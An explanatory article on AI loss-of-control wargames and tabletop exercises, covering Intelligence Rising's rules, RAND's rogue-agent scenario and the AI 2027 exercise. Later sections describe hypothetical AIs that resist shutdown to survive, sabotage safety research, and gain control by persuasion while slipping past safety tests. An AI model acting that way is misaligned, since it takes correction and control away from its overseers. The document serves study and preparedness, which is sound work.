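# Wargames and Tabletop Exercises on AI Loss-of-Control Crises

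## What is an AI crisis exercise, and what is it for?

An AI crisis exercise is a role-play in which people act as governments, AI companies and sometimes AI systems, and work through an imagined emergency. Research institutes, government agencies and non-profit groups run these exercises to think ahead about events with little or no precedent. Many of the scenarios concern loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. Others concern cyberattacks, or a race between countries to build the most capable systems.

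Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, describes a session with about a dozen people in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025). Players took roles such as the US President and the President's chief of staff, and one player represented the whole field of AI safety. Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The result was an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose. Each 30-minute round covered a few months of the scenario in the forecast *AI 2027*, in which AI systems help to build their own successors and surpass humans by the end of 2027. Adler's AI grew more capable with each round, but he had to make its plans himself. He noted that a real superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people across most intellectual tasks) would probably have made better ones.

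### How an exercise runs

Adler was playing a wargame, an exercise in which the players' decisions change what happens next, usually against opposing players. The Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023) applies the term to any interactive event with human players, a scenario and rules, including simulations of natural disasters and economic cooperation. A tabletop exercise is closer to a meeting, in which people in assigned roles discuss how to respond to a developing scenario. Organisers use the two labels loosely. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues call their game Intelligence Rising a tabletop exercise, although its teams compete and their choices change the story.

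The facilitator runs the exercise, presents events and often rules on outcomes. Play proceeds in turns, each representing a set period in the scenario, and the organisers can change the situation with an inject, a new event or piece of information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a two-turn exercise from RAND, a US research organisation, in which players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, they learn that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. At the start of the second turn, set a week later, players learn from an inject that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

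Adjudication means deciding what happens as a result of players' actions. It can be based on the facilitator's judgement, rules, dice or argument. Some games give the job to a "white cell", one or more people who only adjudicate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a white cell helps when players might doubt the facilitator's objectivity.

After the last turn, the players hold a debrief to review what they did and why. RAND's facilitator asks them to reassess their first responses given what they learned later. In some runs, the players also work backwards from the crisis to identify steps that could have prevented or softened it. Notetakers record the discussion throughout, and the organisers then write an after-action report describing what happened and what they conclude from it.

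### Loss of control and misaligned AI

Specialists agree on the general idea of loss of control but disagree on how complete the loss must be. IST's *Q&A* (2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), describes models departing from their authorised constraints until a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the unwanted results. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use. They found that the International AI Safety Report requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. They propose grading events by severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great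 damage and can be contained only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. An exercise about emergency response has to stay in the bounded range for at least part of its length, because players with no chance of containing the AI would have nothing useful to decide.

One possible cause is a misaligned AI, meaning a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended. Adler and the *AI 2027* team believe that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, which is why dice set the values of Adler's character. Even without any wish to do harm, a system with a strong preference for staying switched on could come into conflict with the people trying to stop it. Stix and colleagues add ordinary malfunction as a separate cause, and argue that it could still occur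 after researchers had solved misalignment. Players may not know which cause they are facing. The AI agents in RAND's scenario have no known motives and do not communicate, so the officials have to plan a response while guessing what the agents want, if anything.

### Short and long formats

Exercises also differ in how much work they take and how much detail they produce. Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish decision games, tabletop exercises and full-scale wargames that last several days.

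A decision game takes one to two hours. The facilitator gives the players a prompt, asks what they would do and questions them about their reasons. Often nobody adjudicates, because the decisions are for discussion and do not change the scenario. If there are outcomes, the designer has generally fixed them in advance, as in a Choose Your Own Adventure book. Decision games work online with little loss of data quality. Designers sometimes use them to find out which scenarios are worth exploring at greater length.

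Tabletop exercises need more preparation and playing time, though a single facilitator can often run one. They tend to simplify situations that only a full-scale wargame could model closely. Full-scale wargames take months to plan, sometimes a year or more, and run for several days, sometimes more than a week. They often need several adjudicators, facilitators and notetakers, but they can follow the effects of a decision much further. A two-hour discussion might establish that officials would disconnect a region's data centres, while a game lasting several days could trace how that order would affect the companies, hospitals and allied governments that depend on them.

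The best-known AI exercises are short. RAND's takes two hours and requires no preparation from its players. RAND calls it a tabletop exercise, but its second turn follows a prepared script, which makes it resemble a decision game. The 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied took almost 200 hours, or about four and a half hours each. Smith and colleagues say RAND chose a short format because of the uncertainty around artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Since nobody knows what form a crisis would take, they wanted to put the same scenario to many different groups, which is easier with a light format. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, hundreds of simulations have been run so far. The short format also limits how deeply players can explore the consequences of their decisions. Those in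 the cyberattack scenario wanted to know how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, but two short turns left little time to work that out.

### Teaching, training, testing and research

Organisers run exercises for several reasons, and a single event may have more than one. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game. Its designers want participants to explore plausible futures and become more aware of catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and they expect role-play to teach this better than a lecture would.

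Training has the narrower aim of letting people who would have to work together in an emergency practise doing so. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held its first AI exercise with private companies. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. SecurityWeek describes the scenario as a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, which is a different problem from an AI escaping control. Participants worked on how agencies and companies would share information and whom they would contact.

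An exercise can also test a plan, but for loss of control there is often no plan to test. RAND's players wanted a plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, and said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write one. Gruetzemacher (2026), in a proposed framework for managing loss-of-control incidents, likewise finds that researchers have written a great deal about prevention but very little about what to do once an AI is operating outside human control. For now, a loss-of-control exercise is more likely to expose a missing plan than to find flaws in an existing one. Where a plan does exist, the organisers may be biased towards it. The course slides *Wargaming for Security Analysis* list designing a game to prove that a preferred plan works as a common fault.

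The remaining purpose is research. Schwabe (1994) writes in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming* that a good game yields better understanding, and that gaming, unlike many other analytic techniques, is not a way of solving a problem. RAND's researchers accordingly used their material to ask what the players needed to know, what capabilities they wished they had, and what response plans they thought somebody should write.

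### Bartels's four kinds of policy game

"Research" still covers a wide range of aims. In 2020, Elizabeth Bartels, a designer of national security games, divided games that inform policy into four kinds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise her scheme.

A system exploration game draws out how experts understand a problem and expect it to develop. RAND's cyberattack scenario is a good example. Its players kept returning to who was responsible, because attacks by China, terrorists or a rogue AI called for incompatible responses. The researchers learned more about how the parts of the problem are connected, especially how much depends on identifying the attacker.

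An alternative conditions game changes the circumstances and compares the decisions players make. For example, a designer could give two similar groups the same cyberattack, tell one that China had launched it and the other that an AI had acted alone, and compare their choices. The four runs that Smith and colleagues describe instead gave different players the same scenario, with only small changes between runs. These runs help show which concerns recur across groups, but they do not isolate the effect of changing one fact.

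In an innovation game, the organisers look for options outside current practice. Some of RAND's sessions moved towards this when the players worked backwards from the crisis and discussed shutdown switches for networked machines. Some players thought manufacturers would have to build the switches into the hardware, since an AI that had taken over the software might disable a software switch.

An evaluation game measures what players do against a standard. An AI company might time how long its staff take to detect a runaway agent, revoke its access and alert the authorities, then compare the result with its emergency procedure. This kind of game needs prior agreement on what a good response looks like, which is mostly missing for large loss-of-control incidents.

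### Why the purpose matters

A game's purpose limits what anyone can infer from its results, as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising openly acknowledge. They report that technology companies in the game generally end up racing each other, and that the side losing a race often turns to military action. But the same three people helped design the game, ruled on the players' actions and wrote the study. They acknowledge that they push the story in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games, so their account of the others relied largely on memory.

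The game can still work as a lesson, since a teacher who wants players to feel the pressure to race can reasonably make that pressure strong. But if the players then race, their behaviour is weak evidence about real companies, because the designers chose the incentives. The facilitators do have some reason to treat their sessions as more than teaching. Players can attempt almost any policy they can think of, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. This makes the game a good source of possible moves, though a much poorer guide to how likely each move is.

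Research games have similar limits. RAND's designers wrote the rogue AI agents into the script, so the four runs provide no information about whether such agents will appear, only about what experienced officials would ask for if they did. The Hoover Institution similarly holds that wargames do not predict what will happen in a crisis but can help explain why and how an outcome came about. In War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame*, Bartels advises sponsors that a broad question will probably produce topics for further analysis, while a focused one is more likely to produce a specific hypothesis. In both cases, the testing is done afterwards by other methods.

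### The main exercises

The table lists six exercises or series, only some of which centre on loss of control. Two have not been mentioned yet. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an April 2025 workshop in Washington where participants had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control.

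Some starting dates are approximate. Intelligence Rising grew out of an unstructured role-play in July 2017 and became a tabletop game in 2019. The *AI 2027* team used wargames before it published its forecast in April 2025, according to the summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. A dash marks a detail not given here.

| Exercise and organiser | First year | Length | Players | Does anyone play the AI? | Is loss of control central? | Described by |
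|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and elsewhere | 2017 | About 4.5 hours on average | Usually 8–12; 20–60 at conferences | No | No; the subject is a race to advanced AI | Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
| CISA exercise with AI companies | 2024 | 4 hours | More than 50 | – | No; AI cybersecurity | SecurityWeek |
| *AI 2027* exercise, AI Futures Project | By early 2025 | Rounds of 30 minutes | About 12 in Adler's session | Yes | Yes, if the AI is misaligned | Adler |
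| Robot Insurgency, RAND | 2025 | 2 hours | 10–16 | No | Yes | Smith and colleagues |
| Washington workshop, IST | 2025 | One workshop | – | – | Yes, as a possibility to assess | IST |
| European exercises, RAND Europe, UK AI Security Institute and Mila | Report in 2026 | One session per country | 15–20 | No | No; cyber misuse | Shamir and colleagues |

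## How is Intelligence Rising played?

In Intelligence Rising, teams race to build advanced AI. They negotiate, spy on each other, hire researchers and develop new technology. Loss of control comes up mainly at the end, when a dice roll determines whether the most powerful AI systems in the game are safe.

### From free-form role-play to tabletop game

The game goes back to July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He acted out a possible future for AI with two researchers there, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. The session ended badly for the imagined world, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. Avin later developed the idea with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher.

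For the first two years the game had very few rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. In the free-form games, players chose their own roles, such as military leader, company executive, campaigner or United Nations official, and could attempt anything they had time for. The facilitator decided what happened, sometimes with a random number generator. The designers wanted players to be realistic without being too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of a player's actions was supposed to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

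In one of these games, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 in the game, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but a universal basic income and other social services kept most people content. Someone had built AGI, and informed sources' estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. Much of the story in each game came from the facilitator's own view of how the world works. The games varied so much that the designers found it hard to identify patterns across them.

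The free-form period helped the designers decide which roles to include. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that players who could neither do advanced AI research nor govern those who did had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. The structured game therefore concentrates on two governments and two companies.

The designers wrote the first rules of Intelligence Rising at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. That version had eight roles: the US and Chinese presidents, their defence chiefs, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Alphabet and Tencent. A second workshop followed in February 2020. Two months later, with the pandemic under way, the team began testing an online version that ran on Google Slides and the chat service Discord. In adapting the game, they simplified the technology rules and added formal conditions for winning and losing.

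In-person games resumed in 2022. In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which draws on newer research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI models. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with the policy tree from their study of 43 sessions, so their findings describe play under the earlier rules.

### The game in 2025 and 2026

Technology Strategy Roleplay, a British charity, now runs the game. The game's creators transferred their rights in it to the charity in 2024. The charity was registered on 7 November 2022 and had an income of £306,497 in the year to April 2025, according to Open Charities, a site that republishes official register data.

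CSER lists five versions: an online role-play, a tabletop role-play, an educational board game, a free-form game for large groups, and another free-form game for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers. The board game was the focus of Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* in March 2025. By then, the companies in the game could include OpenAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and organisers could add a team such as Google if enough people came. A shortened version took about three hours, and Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten it further had failed. He also preferred to run it in person because online players tended to get distracted by email.

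Of the 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, AI companies booked four, insurers two, and think tanks or non-profit groups seven. Most of the rest were for students, trainees and academics. In an essay reposted by The Living Library, Google DeepMind says more than 250 people from governments, technology companies, think tanks and elsewhere have taken part. This count is probably incomplete, since 43 games with the usual 8 to 12 players would have involved more people.

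The same essay describes Google DeepMind's plan to help design its own game about AI and science, with Intelligence Rising as the example. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026), the programme entry for a session on 2 June, describes a role-play on that subject called Science 2030. The charity was to present it with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Science 2030 covers five years of AI-assisted research, whereas Intelligence Rising's original subject was a race to the most powerful systems.

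### What each team controls

Every team has a score for each of four resources. Hard power is military strength. Soft power is influence, which a team can use to shape public opinion, attract researchers or promote legislation. Cyber power covers hacking and defence against it, and the budget pays for recruitment and other investments. Both governments and companies have these scores, so Alphabet can defend itself against a Chinese cyberattack or use its influence in Washington.

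Teams also have a supply of AI "talent", which represents researchers, data and computing power. They assign it to research projects, mainly to advance through the technology tree. This is a chart showing which discoveries a team needs before it can attempt others.

The online version divides the tree into two lanes, each rising through numbered levels. One lane covers AI that understands language and models the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. A basic discovery can unlock products, which usually make money, and capabilities, which tend to increase a team's power.

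*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for briefing players, shows three cards from the first level of the language lane. Developing a general language model gives a team one extra unit of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds one to the team's budget, and automated propaganda adds one to its soft power. Safety research has separate places on the tree, so a company that wants a safer system has to use some talent that could have gone toward a more capable one.

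New technology also creates "concerns", which are harmful side effects that the designers wrote into the game in advance. For example, a team that develops automated propaganda might leave governments with a disinformation problem. Players can use their actions to reduce a concern. A neglected concern can lower global stability, a shared score that starts at 7 out of 10. The designers deliberately made companies generate concerns faster than an inattentive government could deal with them.

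The fourth and highest level contains two forms of AI, either of which can end the game. The designers call both radically transformative, meaning that they would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. One is AGI, which in this game means a single system that acts in pursuit of goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems that together can do the same range of work.

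### One turn, step by step

A turn represents two years and lasts about half an hour. The briefing slides allow for four to six turns, while CSER says the story often covers ten to fourteen years.

Teams start the first turn with ten minutes to get into character, agree on a strategy and choose their opening moves. After that they can approach any other team. For example, the US government might offer Alphabet lighter regulation in return for military technology, while China and Tencent plan their research together.

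Each team then chooses two policy actions. Players describe these in their own words instead of picking from a list, and can try to pass a law, bribe a rival's employees or blockade a port. The limit of two forces teams to prioritize. A US team that uses one action to improve the president's chances of re-election and the other to respond to a crisis over Taiwan has no action left for AI policy until the next turn. At the same time, each team assigns all its talent to projects on the technology tree.

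Under the briefing rules, each team must make at least one of its two policy actions public, but it can keep the other action and its research secret. The facilitator works out the results of secret moves privately with the team concerned. A team can therefore publicly sign a treaty and secretly break it in the same turn.

Each team commits to its choices before learning what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves all the choices together. Players therefore have to decide whether to keep a promise before they know whether their rivals will keep theirs.

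Dice rolls decide most uncertain actions. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and each 5 or 6 counts as a success. In the version Avin and colleagues describe, a research project gets one die for each unit of talent. If one success is enough, a project with one unit has a 33% chance of succeeding, and one with three units has a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³). Concentrating talent on one project makes a breakthrough there more likely but leaves no one working on the others.

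Suppose Alphabet puts three units of talent into a general language model. It publicly announces a recruitment drive and secretly strengthens its defences against hacking. In the same turn, China secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research. The facilitator rolls for the language model, the recruitment and the attempted theft, taking account of Alphabet's new defences. If the research succeeds, Alphabet gains a unit of talent and can start work on related products in the next turn. If the theft also succeeds, China may gain from the same breakthrough without Alphabet knowing why.

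Some actions require more judgement from the facilitator. When the US team tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may ask for an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or set the government's soft power against the company's to represent a court battle. After teams sign a treaty, the facilitator can secretly ask each team whether it will comply. Cheating is harder if the teams have put effort into verification. Every two turns, the facilitator also decides a US presidential election with a die roll, after considering the economy, unrest and any foreign interference.

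The facilitator ends the turn by narrating what has happened and updating the scores. Facilitators handled some questions differently, including nationalisation and the safety of advanced AI, so the same plan could succeed in one game and fail in another for reasons that had little to do with the players.

### How teams win or lose

A team can win by developing AGI or CAIS safely. It can also win without finishing the technology tree, by holding a three-point lead over the next-highest team in soft power, hard power, cyber power or budget for a full turn. For example, if China has 8 points of cyber power and its nearest rival has 5, the other teams have one turn to close the gap.

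Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if any team develops AGI or CAIS without sufficient safety measures. The risk of a collective loss gives rivals a reason to cooperate. But the briefing slides list no victory for teams that agree to stop short of the final technology, so a successful pause only prevents a collective loss.

### The final safety check

When a team is ready to deploy AGI or CAIS, the facilitator usually asks whether it wants to delay because of the remaining risk. If the team goes ahead, a die roll determines whether the system is safe. Earlier safety research improves the odds, but some risk normally remains even after careful work under an international agreement.

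Several teams may reach this point in the last turn. Each then rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone. If, for illustration, each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a safe outcome would be 80% with one deployment, 64% with two, and 51% with three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). For three systems to have a combined chance of 80%, each would need about a 93% chance of being safe.

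Even a careful team adds risk when it deploys after another team. If the first team's system has an 80% chance of being safe and the second team's has a 95% chance, the chance that both are safe is 76%. Each team may consider its own odds acceptable while the combined chance of safety falls towards 50%.

The calculation treats the systems as independent, although real companies may use similar safety methods. If all three relied on one method that either worked for all of them or failed for all of them, the chance of a safe outcome would remain 80%. The game's rule also assumes that a safe system cannot stop an unsafe one. Someone who expects the first safe and very powerful AI to protect the world against later mistakes would reject that assumption and see more value in being first.

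### An early online game

The facilitator and several players wrote accounts of one early online game, in which two people played the US government. The US team began by seeking a treaty to restrict research on more powerful AI and make safety research freely available. It secured one after six years of game time. The players called it the Singapore Agreement, after the voice channel where they had negotiated it. Under it, the US government would police Alphabet and the Chinese government would police Tencent.

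Companies that nobody was playing had not signed the agreement, and the facilitator had them continue their research. China had promised not to hack other countries, but its player left that promise out when copying the text into a second draft. The US player, under pressure to finish before the turn ended, signed without noticing. China had been secretly investing in cyber power since the start, and its lead in that area had now brought it close to winning.

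The US team cheated a little by telling Alphabet that it would ignore research into autonomous cyber weapons, which might stop China from winning. Alphabet's player went further and researched human-level decision-making, a step towards AGI. He had wanted to do this in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, so everyone found out. The US team had already used both of its actions for the turn, so it could not stop Alphabet.

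China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. In the facilitator's account, the United States, under a newly elected president, retaliated with nuclear weapons. Alphabet attempted AGI with its one remaining unit of talent, but the roll failed. China won a decisive advantage in cyber power, spent years checking its safety procedures and then deployed CAIS. The roll of a ten-sided die favoured China, and a Chinese-led communist government took control of the world.

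One of the US players found it unsettling to have given up on cooperation so easily, and wanted a version of the game in which everyone could win together. The facilitator thought that Alphabet might well have been able to hide its research in reality, and that dice should have decided whether it succeeded. Instead, a player's confusion about the rules exposed the project, and the two-action limit prevented a response. The collapse is a believable example of how a weak treaty might fail, but these causes were partly specific to the game.

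### What the game represents badly

The designers discuss the omission of start-ups more directly than any other. They built the game around very large companies, and start-ups appeared only as occasional shocks introduced by the facilitator. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that small companies went on to produce many of the most innovative systems. They had made Microsoft a playable company mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. The 2025 version partly fixes the omission by making OpenAI or DeepSeek a team.

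Companies that publish their models for anyone to download are harder to represent. The designers say their game had not captured Mistral and Meta well, for example. Open release matters for the final safety check because thousands of people could modify and run the same system, which four teams taking turns can't represent. If ten independent deployments each had the illustrative 80% chance of being safe, all ten would be safe only 11% of the time. However, copies of one model would share many strengths and faults, so separate rolls would sometimes exaggerate the danger.

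The game's handling of computing power was another weak point. The game combined computing power with researchers and data in a single talent score, which made it easier to run but hid the effects of a chip shortage or an attack on a factory in Taiwan. The designers later created a separate rule for computing power at a participant's request.

Avin and colleagues also deliberately made technology advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality. This kept the politics familiar, since a game set in 2080 would need entirely new leaders and alliances, and it encouraged players to take rapid progress seriously. They explained the choice in every debrief. By 2024, the game's timeline had turned out to be closer to reality than the slower one they had thought likely.

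The focus on presidents and chief executives leaves out people who are affected by AI but have little say over it. Avin and colleagues recognised this in 2020 and suggested that other role-plays could include their perspectives. The powerful roles can also be difficult to play. Most participants came from Europe or North America, and many were less comfortable acting as Chinese leaders than as Western ones. American players also struggled to switch between Democratic and Republican presidents after an election.

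Nobody plays the AI, so if a safety roll fails, the facilitator describes a bad outcome and the game ends. Players never have to work out the goals of an uncontrolled system or try to contain it.

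## What happens when people play out the AI 2027 forecast?

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, developed an exercise alongside its *AI 2027* forecast. One player acts as the AI from the first turn, and everyone else must respond to that player's decisions. Most games end with the creation of superintelligence, but who ends up in control varies.

### The forecast behind the game

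*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in less than three years. Co-author Eli Lifland goes through the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that are good enough at programming to speed up its own research. In early 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's leading model, the numbers that store what the model has learned, and can then run a copy. AI systems then design better AI systems, and within about a year they advance from automating all coding to superintelligence. OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the company carries on, the AI builds successors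 that share its goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design and ends up with an AI that does what people intended, although nobody can be sure of this at the time.

The authors thought the race ending more likely. Lifland says they also tried to write a happy ending in which researchers had much longer than two or three months to make the AI safe, but gave up because they could not make the necessary politics seem realistic. The slowdown ending therefore depends on a few months being enough.

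The authors have revised their dates several times. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2033 to 2035 during the second half of 2025. Forecasts then moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

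The team also compares the scenario with actual events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace, which the two later raised to about 75%. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from that summer, gives a range of 70% to 90%. At 75% of the forecast pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

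A delay of this size matters little to the exercise, because the players could give the starting situation any date. The speed of progress after the start matters much more. In the version AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa played, superintelligence was about nine months away at the start. If it were five years away instead, governments would have time to pass laws, negotiate treaties and hold elections.

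### Setting up a game

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*, more than a dozen exercises with hundreds of people informed the forecast, and the team has now run over 30. An unofficial guide, *AI 2027 — A Teaching Walkthrough*, puts the number of exercises behind the forecast at roughly 25. Because the games helped shape the scenario, a later game that unfolds the same way is not independent support for it.

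The standard game starts in April 2027. A US company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen its weights. The organisers chose this moment because they consider it the last point in the scenario that comes close to a robust prediction. They think that major government intervention is unlikely before then, and that no AI company will soon have good enough security to keep China out. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme measures, so they leave the decisions to the players.

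The opening is still a forecast, and parts of it may be wrong. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported no sign of this by the summer. A game that takes the original scenario as its history may therefore start with a more determined China than the real one.

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. The roles include the US president, the Chinese leadership, the heads of AI companies, Europe, the AI safety community and the AI. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists.

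Each half-hour turn covers a few months, and by default the AI's abilities rise at the pace in the forecast. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, companies have to roll dice for each breakthrough. The fixed schedule saves time and ensures that failed rolls cannot prevent the crisis, though players can still try to stop development by agreement or by force.

The AI player's goals come from dice or from a prepared distribution, which includes aligned goals, misaligned goals and mixtures of the two. Because the goals are set at the start, rather than at deployment as they are in Intelligence Rising, a misaligned AI can spend several turns advising the people who will later decide whether to trust it.

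The organisers describe a wide range of outcomes. Cyberattacks happen in every game, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games have escalated to a third world war. Some governments are so inattentive that the leading company takes over their power. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. The organisers give no counts, so readers can't calculate from their account how often a misaligned AI wins or how much the goals drawn for the AI affect the result.

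The project has also published little about its rules. When it advertised for someone to build an online version, a volunteer who had seen almost nothing about the exercise's mechanics in the summary asked where to find a description. Much depends on the facilitator. A past player, commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, complained that the facilitator had to make quick, improvised rulings on players' inventive strategies. The same person had tried The Endgame, a separate game for about 40 people, and felt they had learned roughly as much in its hour and a half as in the six hours or more of the AI Futures game.

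### Playing an AI that wants to survive

In June 2025, Adler published an account of one of these games in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team ran it, and the players drew on their experience in fields such as AI and national security. The game could follow either of the two written endings or end another way. The players hoped to reach a peaceful outcome and expected to learn something from the attempt even if they failed.

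The self-preserving AI that Adler played poses a different problem from the AI in the written scenario, which, Lifland explains, comes to value power, resources and other broadly useful things for their own sake. Lifland and his coauthors had to choose one set of goals to tell a story, and he recalls giving their choice a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. The exercise uses dice to cover some of the other possibilities.

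An AI like Adler's is hard to recognise because it could sincerely help with medicine, economic policy or even most safety research while people want to keep it running. Even after months of good behaviour, the other players would therefore know little about what it would do once they prepared to shut it down or replace it. It might also resist reasonable precautions, such as a reliable off switch, because they threaten its survival, which it will not give up.

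### A cautious United States and a cautious China

Kwa played two games that changed the character of one government. In the first, the US leadership was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the organisers expect in reality. The scenario resembled "Plan A", the AI Futures Project's recommendation. The project's *AI 2040*, which also drew on tabletop exercises, describes a Plan A in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

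The US team led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. According to Kwa, if the talks failed, the United States would probably win the race, at some risk that its own AI would take over, while China would probably lose the race and face the same risk. China was therefore willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share in the future. When it made a counterproposal, even economic partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it.

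In the second game, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent country instead. Its leaders considered both human extinction and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The AI companies, Europe and the safety community behaved roughly as the organisers expect them to in reality, and this time the AIs won easily.

China had little to offer the United States in exchange for a pause. It could do better safety research and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but the Americans were still ahead and did not take the risk of an AI takeover seriously, so they had little reason to give up their lead. China could warn them about the risk, but they may have found its warnings easy to dismiss because China was losing and stood to gain from a pause.

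Kokotajlo partly disagreed. He accepted that China's position was difficult but thought it could have played more boldly and pressed for a deal much earlier, and he wanted to run the scenario again to see whether China could win. Timing matters to his argument because a nine-month game has only about three to five turns if each covers two or three months. A country that spends the first two on research has used up perhaps half of its chances to negotiate. If China had started a year earlier, it might have found more ways to pressure the United States.

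There was only one game under each condition, so the comparison is weak evidence that American caution leads to a human win and Chinese caution does not. The players, their skill and the AI's goals could all have affected the results. If, for example, humans had a 50% chance of winning each game regardless of who was cautious, a human win in the first and an AI win in the second would happen a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Repeating both games several times with different players and the same AI goals would be a fairer test.

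Kwa's explanation is more useful than the score. It is plausible even without a game that a pause is easier to arrange when the leading country wants one, and the two sessions show how this might work in practice, including Brazil's refusal. They do not show how a US government would come to want a pause. The *AI 2027* team got stuck at about the same point when it tried to write a longer slowdown. The Plan A game avoided the problem by giving the president the right beliefs at the start.

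### Takeover by persuasion

The AIs in the second game gained effective control early, with persuasion skills that were very good but not superhuman. According to Kwa, once AI advice is good enough, every president, general and chief executive has to use it, because anyone who refuses will lose to rivals who accept. The AIs can then influence every important decision and use any quarrel between people to advance their own aims.

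Persuasion can also change the AI itself. The game used OpenAI's model spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, as a reference for what the AI was supposed to do. An AI could follow such rules faithfully and allow people to correct it, but still have slightly different values. If it influences the people who write the rules, they may rewrite them to match its values. The next version can then obey its instructions perfectly and still be dangerous. A check for disobedience would find nothing, because nobody has broken a rule at any stage.

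Safety tests failed in the game for a similar reason. The AI sought a great deal of power but had some ethical limits on how it would get it. The US companies missed this because they mainly tested for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would have avoided anyway. An AI that never lies or hacks could still favour the option that gives it more responsibility whenever someone asks its advice. Each recommendation might be defensible, so only the pattern would be worrying. Kwa does not think good tests for power-seeking or persuasion exist yet, because it is difficult to build realistic situations for measuring either one.

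How far this applies to real AI depends on whether real systems would be as persuasive as those in the game, and Kwa is unsure that they would be. In a role-play, someone playing the president may go along with an AI adviser because the facilitator has ruled that the adviser is convincing. A real president would have years of political habits, a distrustful staff and possibly a competing AI. But Kwa also thinks it quite possible that future systems will both follow their rules and be highly persuasive. As a precaution, he suggests that developers put more weight on making AI accept correction and avoid undue influence over its users.

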